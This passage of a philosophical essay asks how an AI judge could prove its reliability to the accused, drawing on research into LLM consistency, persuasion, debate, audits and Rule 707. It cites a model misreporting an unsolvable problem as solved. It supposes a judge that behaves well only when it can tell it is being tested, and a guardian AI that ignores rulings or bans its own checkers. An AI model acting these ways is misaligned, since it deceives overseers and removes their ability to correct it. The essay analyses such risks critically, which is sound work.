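Other researchers test whether models react to things that shouldn't matter. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) varies, among other things, the prestige of a company or a witness's credentials, and compares the results with human benchmarks. This method doesn't require knowing the right verdict, but somebody still has to decide what is irrelevant. An employer's fame is little evidence of who is lying, but an expert's better training may be a good reason to believe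 her. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that models acting as jurors are influenced by defendants' emotional statements and by the ideology the researchers assigned to them, so the unsympathetic rule-following seen in *Judge AI* doesn't extend to every role. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a separate quality, persuadability, in 20 set-ups.

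*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring accuracy, because it compared bail decisions with whether arrestees went on to miss court dates or commit new crimes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the researchers randomly chose the hearings in which a judge would see a computed risk score. Without the score, the judge required cash bail in about 25 percent of cases, while following the score would have meant requiring it in about 36 percent. Seeing the score didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. The score alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have missed court or committed new crimes. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

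The result may not hold for current models, but the method is still good. It is much harder to apply to Ana's case. A released arrestee either returns to court or doesn't, whereas nothing that happens later is certain to reveal who robbed her house. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focus on risk prediction for this reason, and even there they find mixed results when comparing AI with human judges.

Some critics think accuracy of this kind is the wrong test. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI which perfectly predicted a good human judge's decisions still wouldn't be judging validly, because its predictions would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Ben could raise this objection to how the system reaches its verdicts even if he agreed that it never made a mistake.

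### Comparisons that hold whatever the weights

Some procedures are worse than others however one weighs the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a tea-leaf reader convicts half of the 1,000 accused people at random. He frees 400 of the guilty and convicts 100 of the innocent, while A and B each make fewer mistakes of both kinds. He could convict fewer innocent people by convicting fewer people overall, but if he convicted 1 person in 200, he would punish one innocent person and catch only 4 of the 800 guilty. Method A with Nozick's roulette wheel also punishes one innocent person, but it catches 76 of the guilty. Tea-leaf reading is therefore the worse choice on any weighting that gives some importance to both kinds of mistake.

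A guardian AI could beat Ana in the same way, but a low rate of false conviction wouldn't be enough. If their rates of false conviction are still 5 percent and 0.1 percent, and Ana convicts 90 percent of the guilty while the guardian convicts 98 percent, the guardian is better on both counts. If that also holds within each group it judges, nobody needs a theory of values to conclude that the guardian is better. But if it convicted only 80 percent of the guilty, it would free about eight more guilty people than Ana for each additional innocent person it spared, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was an improvement.

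They could settle many such disagreements without agreeing on an exact weight. If everyone thought a false conviction was between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false acquittal, they would all prefer A to B, because B is better only when the weight is above 25. Their differences in values would affect the comparison only if some people's weights were below 25 and others' were above it.

This suggests a better way to define Nozick's "neighborhood" than by the rate of false conviction alone. A procedure would fall outside the neighborhood only if it did worse than the alternatives on every reasonable weighting. The agency could then ban tea leaves, but people who use B would have to tolerate A, even though A convicts innocent people five times as often. Somebody would still have to make a value judgment about which weights are reasonable, but it is much easier to agree that a weight of a million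 is absurd than to choose between 20 and 30.

More evidence could settle some of the remaining disputes. Spencer suggests studying cases in which the truth is likely to come out later. Researchers could give the same case files, without the answers, to Ana, the agency's staff and an AI, and count both kinds of mistake for each group of suspects. They could also stage thefts, so that they know from the start who is guilty. Such tests might show that one judge makes fewer mistakes of both kinds for every group, in which case the defenders of accuracy would be right about that comparison.

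If the tests instead produced something like A and B, no further measurement could show whether sparing one innocent person is worth freeing 25 robbers, so the Kantians are right that somebody would have to choose.

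## Can a judge prove its reliability to the people it judges?

Suppose people agreed on how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, and the guardian AI made fewer of both than anyone else. Ben would still have no reason to trust its verdict until he learned this. The right to be shown entitles him to information about the procedure's reliability, but if that information comes from the judge he doubts, he will doubt the information too.

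This problem is worst for the two groups in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, each sure that its own method is reliable and the other's is dangerous. Nozick wrote that their disagreement may extend "all the way up the ladder of procedures". Suppose one group holds trials, the other reads tea leaves, and they reach the same verdict in 55 of 100 cases. If each group checks the other's verdicts by its own method, each will report that it got all 100 cases right and the other got 45 wrong. A newcomer who had only these two reports couldn't tell which group to avoid.

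### Checking a fuel gauge against itself

Both groups have made the same error. The philosopher William Alston introduced the phrase *epistemically circular* for an argument that defends a source's reliability by relying on what that source reports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* illustrates this with Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, who has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. When the gauge reads full, she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She does the same when it reads a quarter. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, but a broken gauge would have the same record, because she never compared it with anything else.

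An agency that reviews its old convictions by repeating its own procedure is doing what Roxanne did. The review may reveal that staff skipped a step, but it can't reveal a fault in the procedure itself.

A judge can also simply say that it is reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought this as useless as asking a man whether he is honest. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, David James Barnett (2013; not the Barnett who replied to Nozick) imagines an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor asks an islander whether he is a knight, and the islander says yes. If 100 of each live there, all the knights, all the knaves and about half the fools would have said yes. The answer therefore raises the chance that he is a knight from 33 to 40 percent, but only by making it less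 likely that he is a fool, and it doesn't help the visitor tell a knight from a knave.

Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that there is no special problem with a source vouching for its own reliability. If you have no reason to think a source is reliable, you shouldn't trust it about anything, including its own reliability. If this is correct, and Ben has no reason to trust the guardian about the robbery, he has no reason to trust its figures about its own accuracy either.

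This is a practical worry for AI. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that a model can notice that a problem has no solution and still claim to have solved it. The model's account of its own work is then wrong about something it had already noticed.

The charge of circularity can go too far, though. Alston argued that nobody can show that eyesight, memory or reasoning is reliable without relying on it at some point. If a judge had to prove its reliability without assuming anything, no judge could do it, and by the same standard Ben could not defend his memory of where he was that night.

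The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a solution by distinguishing two meanings of "showing". You can show something by having a good argument with justified premises, whether or not anyone else accepts them, or you can show it to a particular audience by using premises that audience accepts. The second meaning better fits the right to be shown, since the information is for the person about to face judgment. It also requires less than a proof that assumes nothing. Ben and the agency both trust their eyes and can count, so a test that relies only on looking and counting isn't circular between them. A man who trusts only tea leaves might reject even that test, but the right to be shown doesn't depend on convincing him.

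Nozick's later work on knowledge explains what is wrong with self-certification, which means using a procedure, or the word of whoever runs it, to vouch for that procedure's reliability. In 1981 he proposed that you know something only if you wouldn't have believed it had it been false. A guru would say he was reliable even if he weren't, so someone who relies on his word would have believed in him either way. Most philosophers now reject this condition as a general requirement for knowledge, partly because it rules out some ordinary knowledge about things nobody has observed. But it is still useful to ask whether a bad judge would have produced the same evidence.

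### What a test is worth to someone who doubts

Suppose Ben is already 90 percent confident that the guardian is a good judge, as he would be if it came from a batch of 1,000 judges, 900 of them good. The table shows how many of the 900 good judges and the 100 others would supply each of three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Good judges (of 900) | Bad judges (of 100) | Ben's confidence afterwards |
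|---|---|---|---|
| **Says it is reliable** | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| **Passes a test that 95% of good and 20% of bad judges pass** | 855 | 20 | 98% |
| **Passes a test that 95% of both pass** | 855 | 95 | 90% |

Ben's confidence doesn't change when the judge claims to be reliable, because every judge claims that. It rises to about 98 percent when the judge passes the outside test, because most bad judges fail it. If bad judges passed a test as often as good ones, a pass wouldn't change his confidence either, however hard the test looked.

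Tests can also bring Nozick's two groups closer to agreement. Suppose Ana thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the agency's procedure is good. One pass on the better test raises this to about 35 percent, a second to 71 percent and a third to 92 percent. These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that a bad judge who passes one is no more likely to pass the next. After three passes, Ana and Ben nearly agree, even though their estimates started very far apart.

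They agree only because they accept the same pass rates. If Ana believes that bad judges pass 95 percent of the time, a hundred passes won't change her mind. The most important number is therefore how often a *bad* judge would pass, and the hardest bad judge to catch is one that can tell when it is being tested. If the guardian can distinguish a staged theft from a real one, it could judge the staged ones carefully and the real ones in favour of whoever controls it. The bottom row of the table would then apply, while Ben would believe that the middle one did.

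### Proofs and verdicts

In mathematics, an AI can show its superiority to people who could never have matched it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. In the table's terms, almost no bad proofs pass. Anyone can run the program, and although they still have to check that the formal statement means what its author says it means, they don't have to trust the author. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples of what AI can now do: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers.

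No program can check in this way whether Ben robbed Ana, but some verdicts do come with something people can check. Suppose the guardian works out from Ben's movements that he buried Ana's silver behind a shed, and the neighbours dig there and find it. They can confirm that the silver is there, even though they couldn't have worked out where it was. The find is good evidence that the guardian knows something about the robbery. It is weaker evidence against Ben, because somebody else may have buried the silver, and a guardian that controls machines could have buried it itself. Many other verdicts come with nothing to check. If the case depends on which of two neighbours is lying, for example, the guardian can only say which one it believes.

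In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where people can easily verify success and its performance on open-ended ones. They have begun to test AI agents on long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests and expect AI to keep improving quickly, so this result may not last.

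A verdict of guilt is either true or false, like a theorem, but no simple test settles whether it is right, so it shares something with both sides of this division. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the chasm, a guardian's excellent record in mathematics is only weak evidence that it weighs testimony well. It is some evidence, since a system that couldn't follow an argument would be a poor judge, but the neighbours shouldn't treat 1,000 correct proofs as 1,000 correct verdicts.

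### Asking the same question again

People can learn something about a judge's reliability without knowing any of the right answers, by giving it the same case twice. If the two verdicts differ, one of them is wrong. Suppose the guardian judges 100 case files twice each and contradicts itself on one. At least one of its 200 verdicts was wrong, so its error rate on these files was at least 0.5 percent.

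Kelly and colleagues measured this sort of consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 AI models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. For the weakest model, the gap between solving a family at least sometimes and solving it reliably was 80 percentage points.

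These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, since the researchers built each family around a question that at least one model had already got wrong. If the guardian judges Ben only once, his risk depends on its single-try error rate, not on the stricter measure. But even a guardian with a high single-try score might have reached a different verdict if a witness had used slightly different words, and Ben could reasonably object to a conviction that depended on that. He also has reason to ask what kind of evidence convicted him. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text. A guardian with the same weakness would judge Ana's written statement more reliably than the camera footage.

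Models with similar scores can also differ in consistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 whose first-run scores were too close to separate with confidence. On one set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Astra got all 25 right in every run, while GPT-6 Sol got only 16 right in every run.

Consistency tests expose Barnett's fools but not his knaves, because a judge that always believes the richer witness will give the same wrong verdict each time it hears the case. Changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the witness's address, would expose that bias, but only if somebody thought to try it.

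### Being convinced by a judge

Nozick left it to the accused to weigh the information. Ben might read the guardian's explanation, question the guardian for an hour, and be convinced. His agreement is weaker evidence that the guardian is reliable if an unreliable guardian could have convinced him too.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that it could. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems or humans used text conversations to try to change people's views on British policy questions or to raise money for charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and earned bonuses for success, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did on a 100-point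 scale. In the charity experiment, AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with a conversation that made no appeal.

The number of claims probably explains most of this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

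These were mostly political opinions, which people may hold more loosely than a belief about whether they are getting a fair trial. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but Ben's punishment may be over by then. If the guardian has to explain itself to him, the result at human speed suggests that it should make few claims, make them slowly, and leave him time to check them.

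People seem to need, above all, a way to check a judge's answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser before answering again. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good adviser 67 percent of the time and the bad one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the bad adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the good one 38 percent, though the experiments found no reliable difference between the two. Flattery was the persuasion strategy most closely linked to success.

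A defendant is in the same position as the people who got no feedback. Courts rarely learn afterwards who was guilty, so the public could deal with a bad guardian for years without noticing, and its popularity would be poor evidence of its accuracy. People could judge its accuracy much better if they knew the answers to some of the cases, which is the strongest reason for publishing results from cases with known answers.

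### Letting a second AI argue back

A jury hears from both the prosecution and the defense. AI researchers have tried the same idea as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The human judges couldn't see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Judges got 60 percent right with no help, 78 percent after questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, and 88 percent after a debate. In tests with AI models as judges, accuracy rose when both debaters were made more persuasive, but fell when the single AI was.

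Given this result, an argument between the guardian and an equally capable AI assigned to find mistakes in the verdict would be more useful to Ben than the guardian's own explanation. But the judges in this experiment had quotations they knew were genuine, so they had a little evidence that didn't depend on either debater, whereas witnesses' memories can't be verified that way.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that later research has been less encouraging about debates without such a hidden text. They ran their own experiments on little-known scientific developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a lone adviser made no significant difference. Debate helped some AI judges and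 seemed to hurt others. Weighted voting by several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

The improvement is real, but 65 percent accuracy is far too low for a jury. Debate may be more useful for protecting people who are already right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people with mainstream views about COVID-19 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of sessions after a debate, compared with 22.9 percent after hearing a lone adviser. This gives Ben's neighbours a good reason never to let the guardian be the only one to explain its verdict.

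The method may also weaken when people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared several methods of supervision. In that work, debate did best, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Judges nobody can follow

A sufficiently advanced guardian might reach its verdicts by reasoning that no human could follow, with or without a debate. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher called government by algorithm "algocracy" and argued that it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even good ones, when people can no longer understand or take part in the process that produces them. He modelled the argument on Estlund's objection to rule by those who know best. He doubted that either resisting or accommodating such systems would work without sacrificing other things people value.

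One reply is that people already trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and are right to. Few passengers could check an aircraft engineer's calculations, and patients have operations without understanding every step of the anaesthetist's reasoning. Nozick's right to be shown that a procedure is reliable doesn't require that kind of understanding either. A list of the guardian's past results might satisfy it, even if people couldn't follow the guardian's reasoning.

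But passengers trust engineers because aeroplanes nearly always land safely and everyone can see when one doesn't, not just because engineers know more. A wrongful conviction looks just like a correct one from the outside, so people who defer to judges must rely on something other than visible success, partly the reasons judges give. If the guardian says it convicted Ben because a neighbour saw him at the window, Ben can reply that the neighbour was in hospital that week. If it gives no reasons he can understand, he can't correct the mistake, and the guardian may never find out about it. Danaher's worry about taking part is therefore partly a worry about accuracy.

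An extremely good judge might not need Ben's corrections. A defender of the guardian could argue that Ben can submit everything he knows without seeing the reasoning, and that the guardian would notice the hospital record by itself. But Ben would need evidence that the guardian is that good, and he can't get it from the guardian's confidence.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude AI models, covers a similar case, in which an AI may be right but people can't verify it. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. But it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic asks Claude to hold back even when it might be confident, and correct, that acting against its overseers would be for the best,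 because people don't have Claude's evidence and should be able to trust it on the evidence they do have. Anthropic accepts that this may sometimes lead to a worse outcome. It also says that it doesn't treat Claude's agreement with the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude was trained on it.

Under the right to be shown, Ana must prove her method, however good it is. The constitution places the same burden on an AI that may know far more than the people around it, and asks the AI to accept it voluntarily. A guardian that followed this rule wouldn't enforce a verdict over the objections of its legitimate overseers just because it was sure. People would still need evidence that it followed the rule, since a guardian that only pretended to would say the same things.

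### Evidence that would be enough

To satisfy the right to be shown, a judge needs results that a bad judge would have been unlikely to produce, in a form that Ben can check without trusting the judge. Someone other than the judge should choose the test cases, and the judge shouldn't be able to tell them from real ones. The published record should include every case and give false convictions and false acquittals separately for each group of suspects. Ben, or someone he trusts who understands statistics, should be able to rerun some of the cases with the details changed. He should also learn what evidence decided his own case, in time to answer it. Assessors who depend on the judge for their jobs add little evidence beyond the judge's own claim to be reliable.

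Such a record has to be long if the claimed error rate is low. A judge that wrongly convicts a share *e* of innocent people has a probability of (1 − *e*)^*n* of clearing *n* innocent suspects in a row. For a judge with an error rate of 0.1 percent, this probability falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3,000. People who watched the guardian clear 3,000 innocent suspects without a mistake could therefore be fairly confident that its error rate was no higher than 0.1 percent. Clearing only 100 would be very weak support for the same claim, because a judge with a 1 percent error rate would do the same more than a third of the time.

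Ana claims much less, so she needs fewer cases. She could rule out an error rate of 10 percent by clearing 29 innocent suspects in a row. But with her actual error rate of 5 percent, she would manage this less than a quarter of the time, so she would probably need a longer test that allowed for some mistakes. The right to be shown therefore favours enforcers that have handled many real cases, even when smaller enforcers are just as good. Ana's best chance is to write down her method and be tested on staged cases, or to adopt a method that others have already tested. Nozick's wording helps her a little, since she may show that her procedure is no less reliable than others in use, but she needs access to their results to make the comparison.

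An innocent person convicted by a judge has reason to doubt its reliability, even if the earlier evidence for it was excellent. Suppose the guardian has passed its tests, Ben is 98 percent confident that it is a good judge, and it then convicts him of a robbery he knows he didn't commit. If good judges convict 0.1 percent of innocent people and bad ones convict 5 percent, his confidence should drop to just under 50 percent. Nozick asked whether an innocent man whom a fair court has sentenced to prison or death may escape, but didn't settle the question. Ben's doubt is reasonable, but his neighbours can't share it, because they have only his word that he is innocent, and he would have said the same if he were guilty.

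## Can anyone but the strongest party set and enforce the standard?

Good evidence about a judge has to come from somebody other than the judge, and then somebody has to act on it. Suppose Ana's neighbours stage forty thefts and give the dominant agency an innocent suspect in each. The agency convicts six of them, and its managers reply that the test was unfair. What happens next depends on who does four jobs:

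- writing the standard, such as a limit of 5 percent on false convictions
- testing the judge against it
- ruling on whether the judge passed, and on any complaint about the test
- enforcing the ruling, for instance by closing the agency's courts until they improve

When Nozick's agency judges Ana's method, its staff do all four jobs: they write the list of acceptable procedures, examine hers, decide whether it passes, and punish her if she uses it anyway. The charge that his argument lets power set the standard is hardest to answer in this case, because nobody else's judgment affects the result. If other people did the first three jobs, the agency would only be enforcing their conclusions.

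### Expert evidence in American courts

A federal judge deciding whether a jury may hear an expert witness has much the same task as the agency's examiners, because she must assess a method she may never have used. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, how often it errs, whether any standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must show that the method is more likely than not reliable.

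In US federal courts, different people do most of the jobs involved in setting and enforcing the standard for expert testimony. A committee of judges and lawyers drafts the evidence rules, the Supreme Court adopts them, and Congress can reject them. Scientists test the methods, often long before the trial, and the opposing side looks for faults. The trial judge then decides whether the testimony is reliable enough and, if it isn't, keeps it from the jury. The losing side can appeal, but since *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) an appeals court overturns such a ruling only for abuse of discretion.

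A method of unknown reliability fails this test, as it fails Nozick's, but the consequence is far milder. The jury doesn't hear the expert, and nobody punishes her for using her method.

Dividing these jobs among different parties hasn't always ensured that anyone tested the procedures. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Research Council concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence consistently to one particular person. Judges had kept admitting other methods for sixteen years after *Daubert*. Courts also don't apply the *Daubert* test to their own central procedure, the jury trial. Nobody has to state a jury's error rate, though a fingerprint examiner may have to state hers before testifying to one.

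### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that reaches the jury without an expert. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The defendant's lawyer could cross-examine that witness but not the chatbot.

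Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft from the committee Furman chairs, under which an expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless studies show that the system seldom errs.

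This comes close to Nozick's right to be shown, because Ben would get the information whether or not it convinced him. Some commenters on the original proposal thought AI might one day be "self-validating". Under the revised draft, the side relying on such a system would still have to convince a judge.

The rule is still a proposal, and the committee declined to advance it in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium the committee scheduled for October 2026 on questions including whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*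 reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the original proposal, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department prosecutes federal crimes, so the rule would sometimes bind it, and it lost the vote eight to one. No one can outvote Nozick's agency. But while the rule is stalled, the gap Bellin describes remains.

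### An arbitrator that both sides choose

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone, and both sides had to agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues the final award.

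The Association both writes the procedure and is responsible for testing its own product. The human arbitrator rules, and ordinary courts enforce the award. A party who thinks the award is wrong has little recourse, because American courts set awards aside only on narrow grounds such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers.

This is much easier to accept than anything the agency does to Ana, because a builder who distrusts the system can refuse to use it. Ben can't be given the same choice, because a robber would refuse every court likely to convict him.

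The value of the human review depends on how carefully the reviewers read the drafts. If they changed 2 drafts in 100, the drafts might be excellent or the reviewers might be signing whatever they received. The Association could find out by slipping in drafts with deliberate mistakes and counting how many the reviewers caught.

### Assessors inside an AI company

AI companies hold most of the information about their own systems, so outsiders who want to test them usually need the companies to give them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent over eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, interviewing staff and examining internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its AI for the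 work. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

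Readers therefore have METR's conclusion but not most of the best evidence for it. The redactions matter more because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another researcher might have chosen a different one. If an assessor reviewed the guardian AI on these terms, Ben would learn the assessor's opinion of the guardian but not the information he needs to judge for himself.

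The redactions may well be justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that the company gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR has seen the evidence, so it can tell much better than the public can whether the redactions are justified.

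METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic made the official ruling under its own policy.

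The terms of such assessments have varied. Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary of its evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR signed off on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR noted no important redactions beyond those it marked. A company with the right to censor an assessor may not use it, but an assessor who wants to be invited back still has a reason to be careful about what it writes.

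SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also cites social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, of a kind that might disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. The objection is strong against treating METR as an enforcer but weaker against treating it as a tester, because legislators, customers and rival researchers can act on its findings, much as Smith expected third parties to act on a public trial.

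The standard itself may also be unfinished. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing while there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. If she is right, redactions hide the basis of one conclusion and also withhold the kind of evidence researchers need to develop a better standard.

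### Audits that the law requires

A legislature can require a company to admit an outside assessor. SB 315, which became law in Illinois in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Outside auditors will do the testing, and the state can enforce the requirement. A developer that objects can go to court or lobby to change the law, but it can't lawfully skip the audit.

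Requiring a company to be audited doesn't make its auditors independent, though. If they measure the company only against a safety plan it wrote, the company still sets much of the standard. If it also chooses and pays them, they have a commercial reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The auditors did the same work in both groups,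 so the improvement came from changing whom they depended on. AI systems are harder to audit than factory emissions, but the same three changes would be worth making.

### When the judged party has all the force

Courts have sometimes gotten parties much stronger than themselves to obey their rulings. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. The Court had no troops to enforce the order against Nixon, who commanded the armed forces, but he complied and resigned about two weeks later.

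The philosopher David Hume explained why this is possible in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". A president who defies a court needs officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. The strongest party in a human society is a large number of people, most of whom could stop cooperating.

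Nozick's agency depends on people in the same way. Ana can't resist it alone, but if the neighbours' test showed that the agency had convicted six of forty innocent suspects, some of its guards might refuse to enforce its verdicts. A guardian AI that controls its own machines, power stations and repair shops has no guards who could refuse. People could still write its code, test it and rule that it had failed, but the AI could ignore their ruling.

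So the division of jobs survives only if the guardian obeys rulings against it or if people keep some force that it doesn't control. They might control its electricity supply, or make its machines stop unless a human court renews their authority every month. They would also need something to replace it. If nobody had run a human court for fifty years, people might be afraid to shut the guardian off even if they could. They could reduce this problem by continuing to send some cases to human judges, even if those judges made more mistakes than the guardian.

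### A guardian that bans its own checkers

The guardian might forbid anyone from building a system strong enough to check it, on the grounds that such a system could start a war. Nozick's limit on suppressing rivals would still protect a switch that a human court operates, because the switch does nothing until the court decides to use it.

A checker that acts by itself whenever it detects a mistake is more like Nozick's weapon on a countdown. The guardian could fairly ask the checker's builders to show that it is reliable. But then the guardian would be deciding whether to allow the only system able to correct it, and it might sincerely judge every such system too dangerous. The builders could also point out that the guardian uses force without waiting for a further human decision. If that alone is a reason to ban a machine, people had the same reason to ban the guardian before anyone switched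 it on.

The guardian's argument also leaves out the danger of an unchecked guardian. Suppose an unchecked guardian has a 3 percent chance of going badly wrong, and a checker would catch two-thirds of those failures but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster of its own. The total risk is then about 2 percent with the checker and 3 percent without it. With other numbers the ban would reduce the risk, but Ana has no reason to accept the guardian's estimate of its own chance of failure.

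The dangers needn't be equal anyway, because stopping a guardian takes much less power than ruling in its place. A device that can only cut off the guardian's electricity couldn't conquer anyone, so the guardian has a very poor case against it, even if it might have a good one against a second army.

### Does every system end in power?

Defenders of Nozick can reply that his critics are asking for something no legal system provides. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that anyone who puts the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above the sovereign, with the power to punish him. That judge is then the real sovereign and needs another judge above him, "and so continually without end". The series has to stop somewhere, so somebody always makes the final decision, and only power makes others accept it. Justice Robert Jackson similarly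 remarked in 1953 that the members of the US Supreme Court were "infallible only because we are final".

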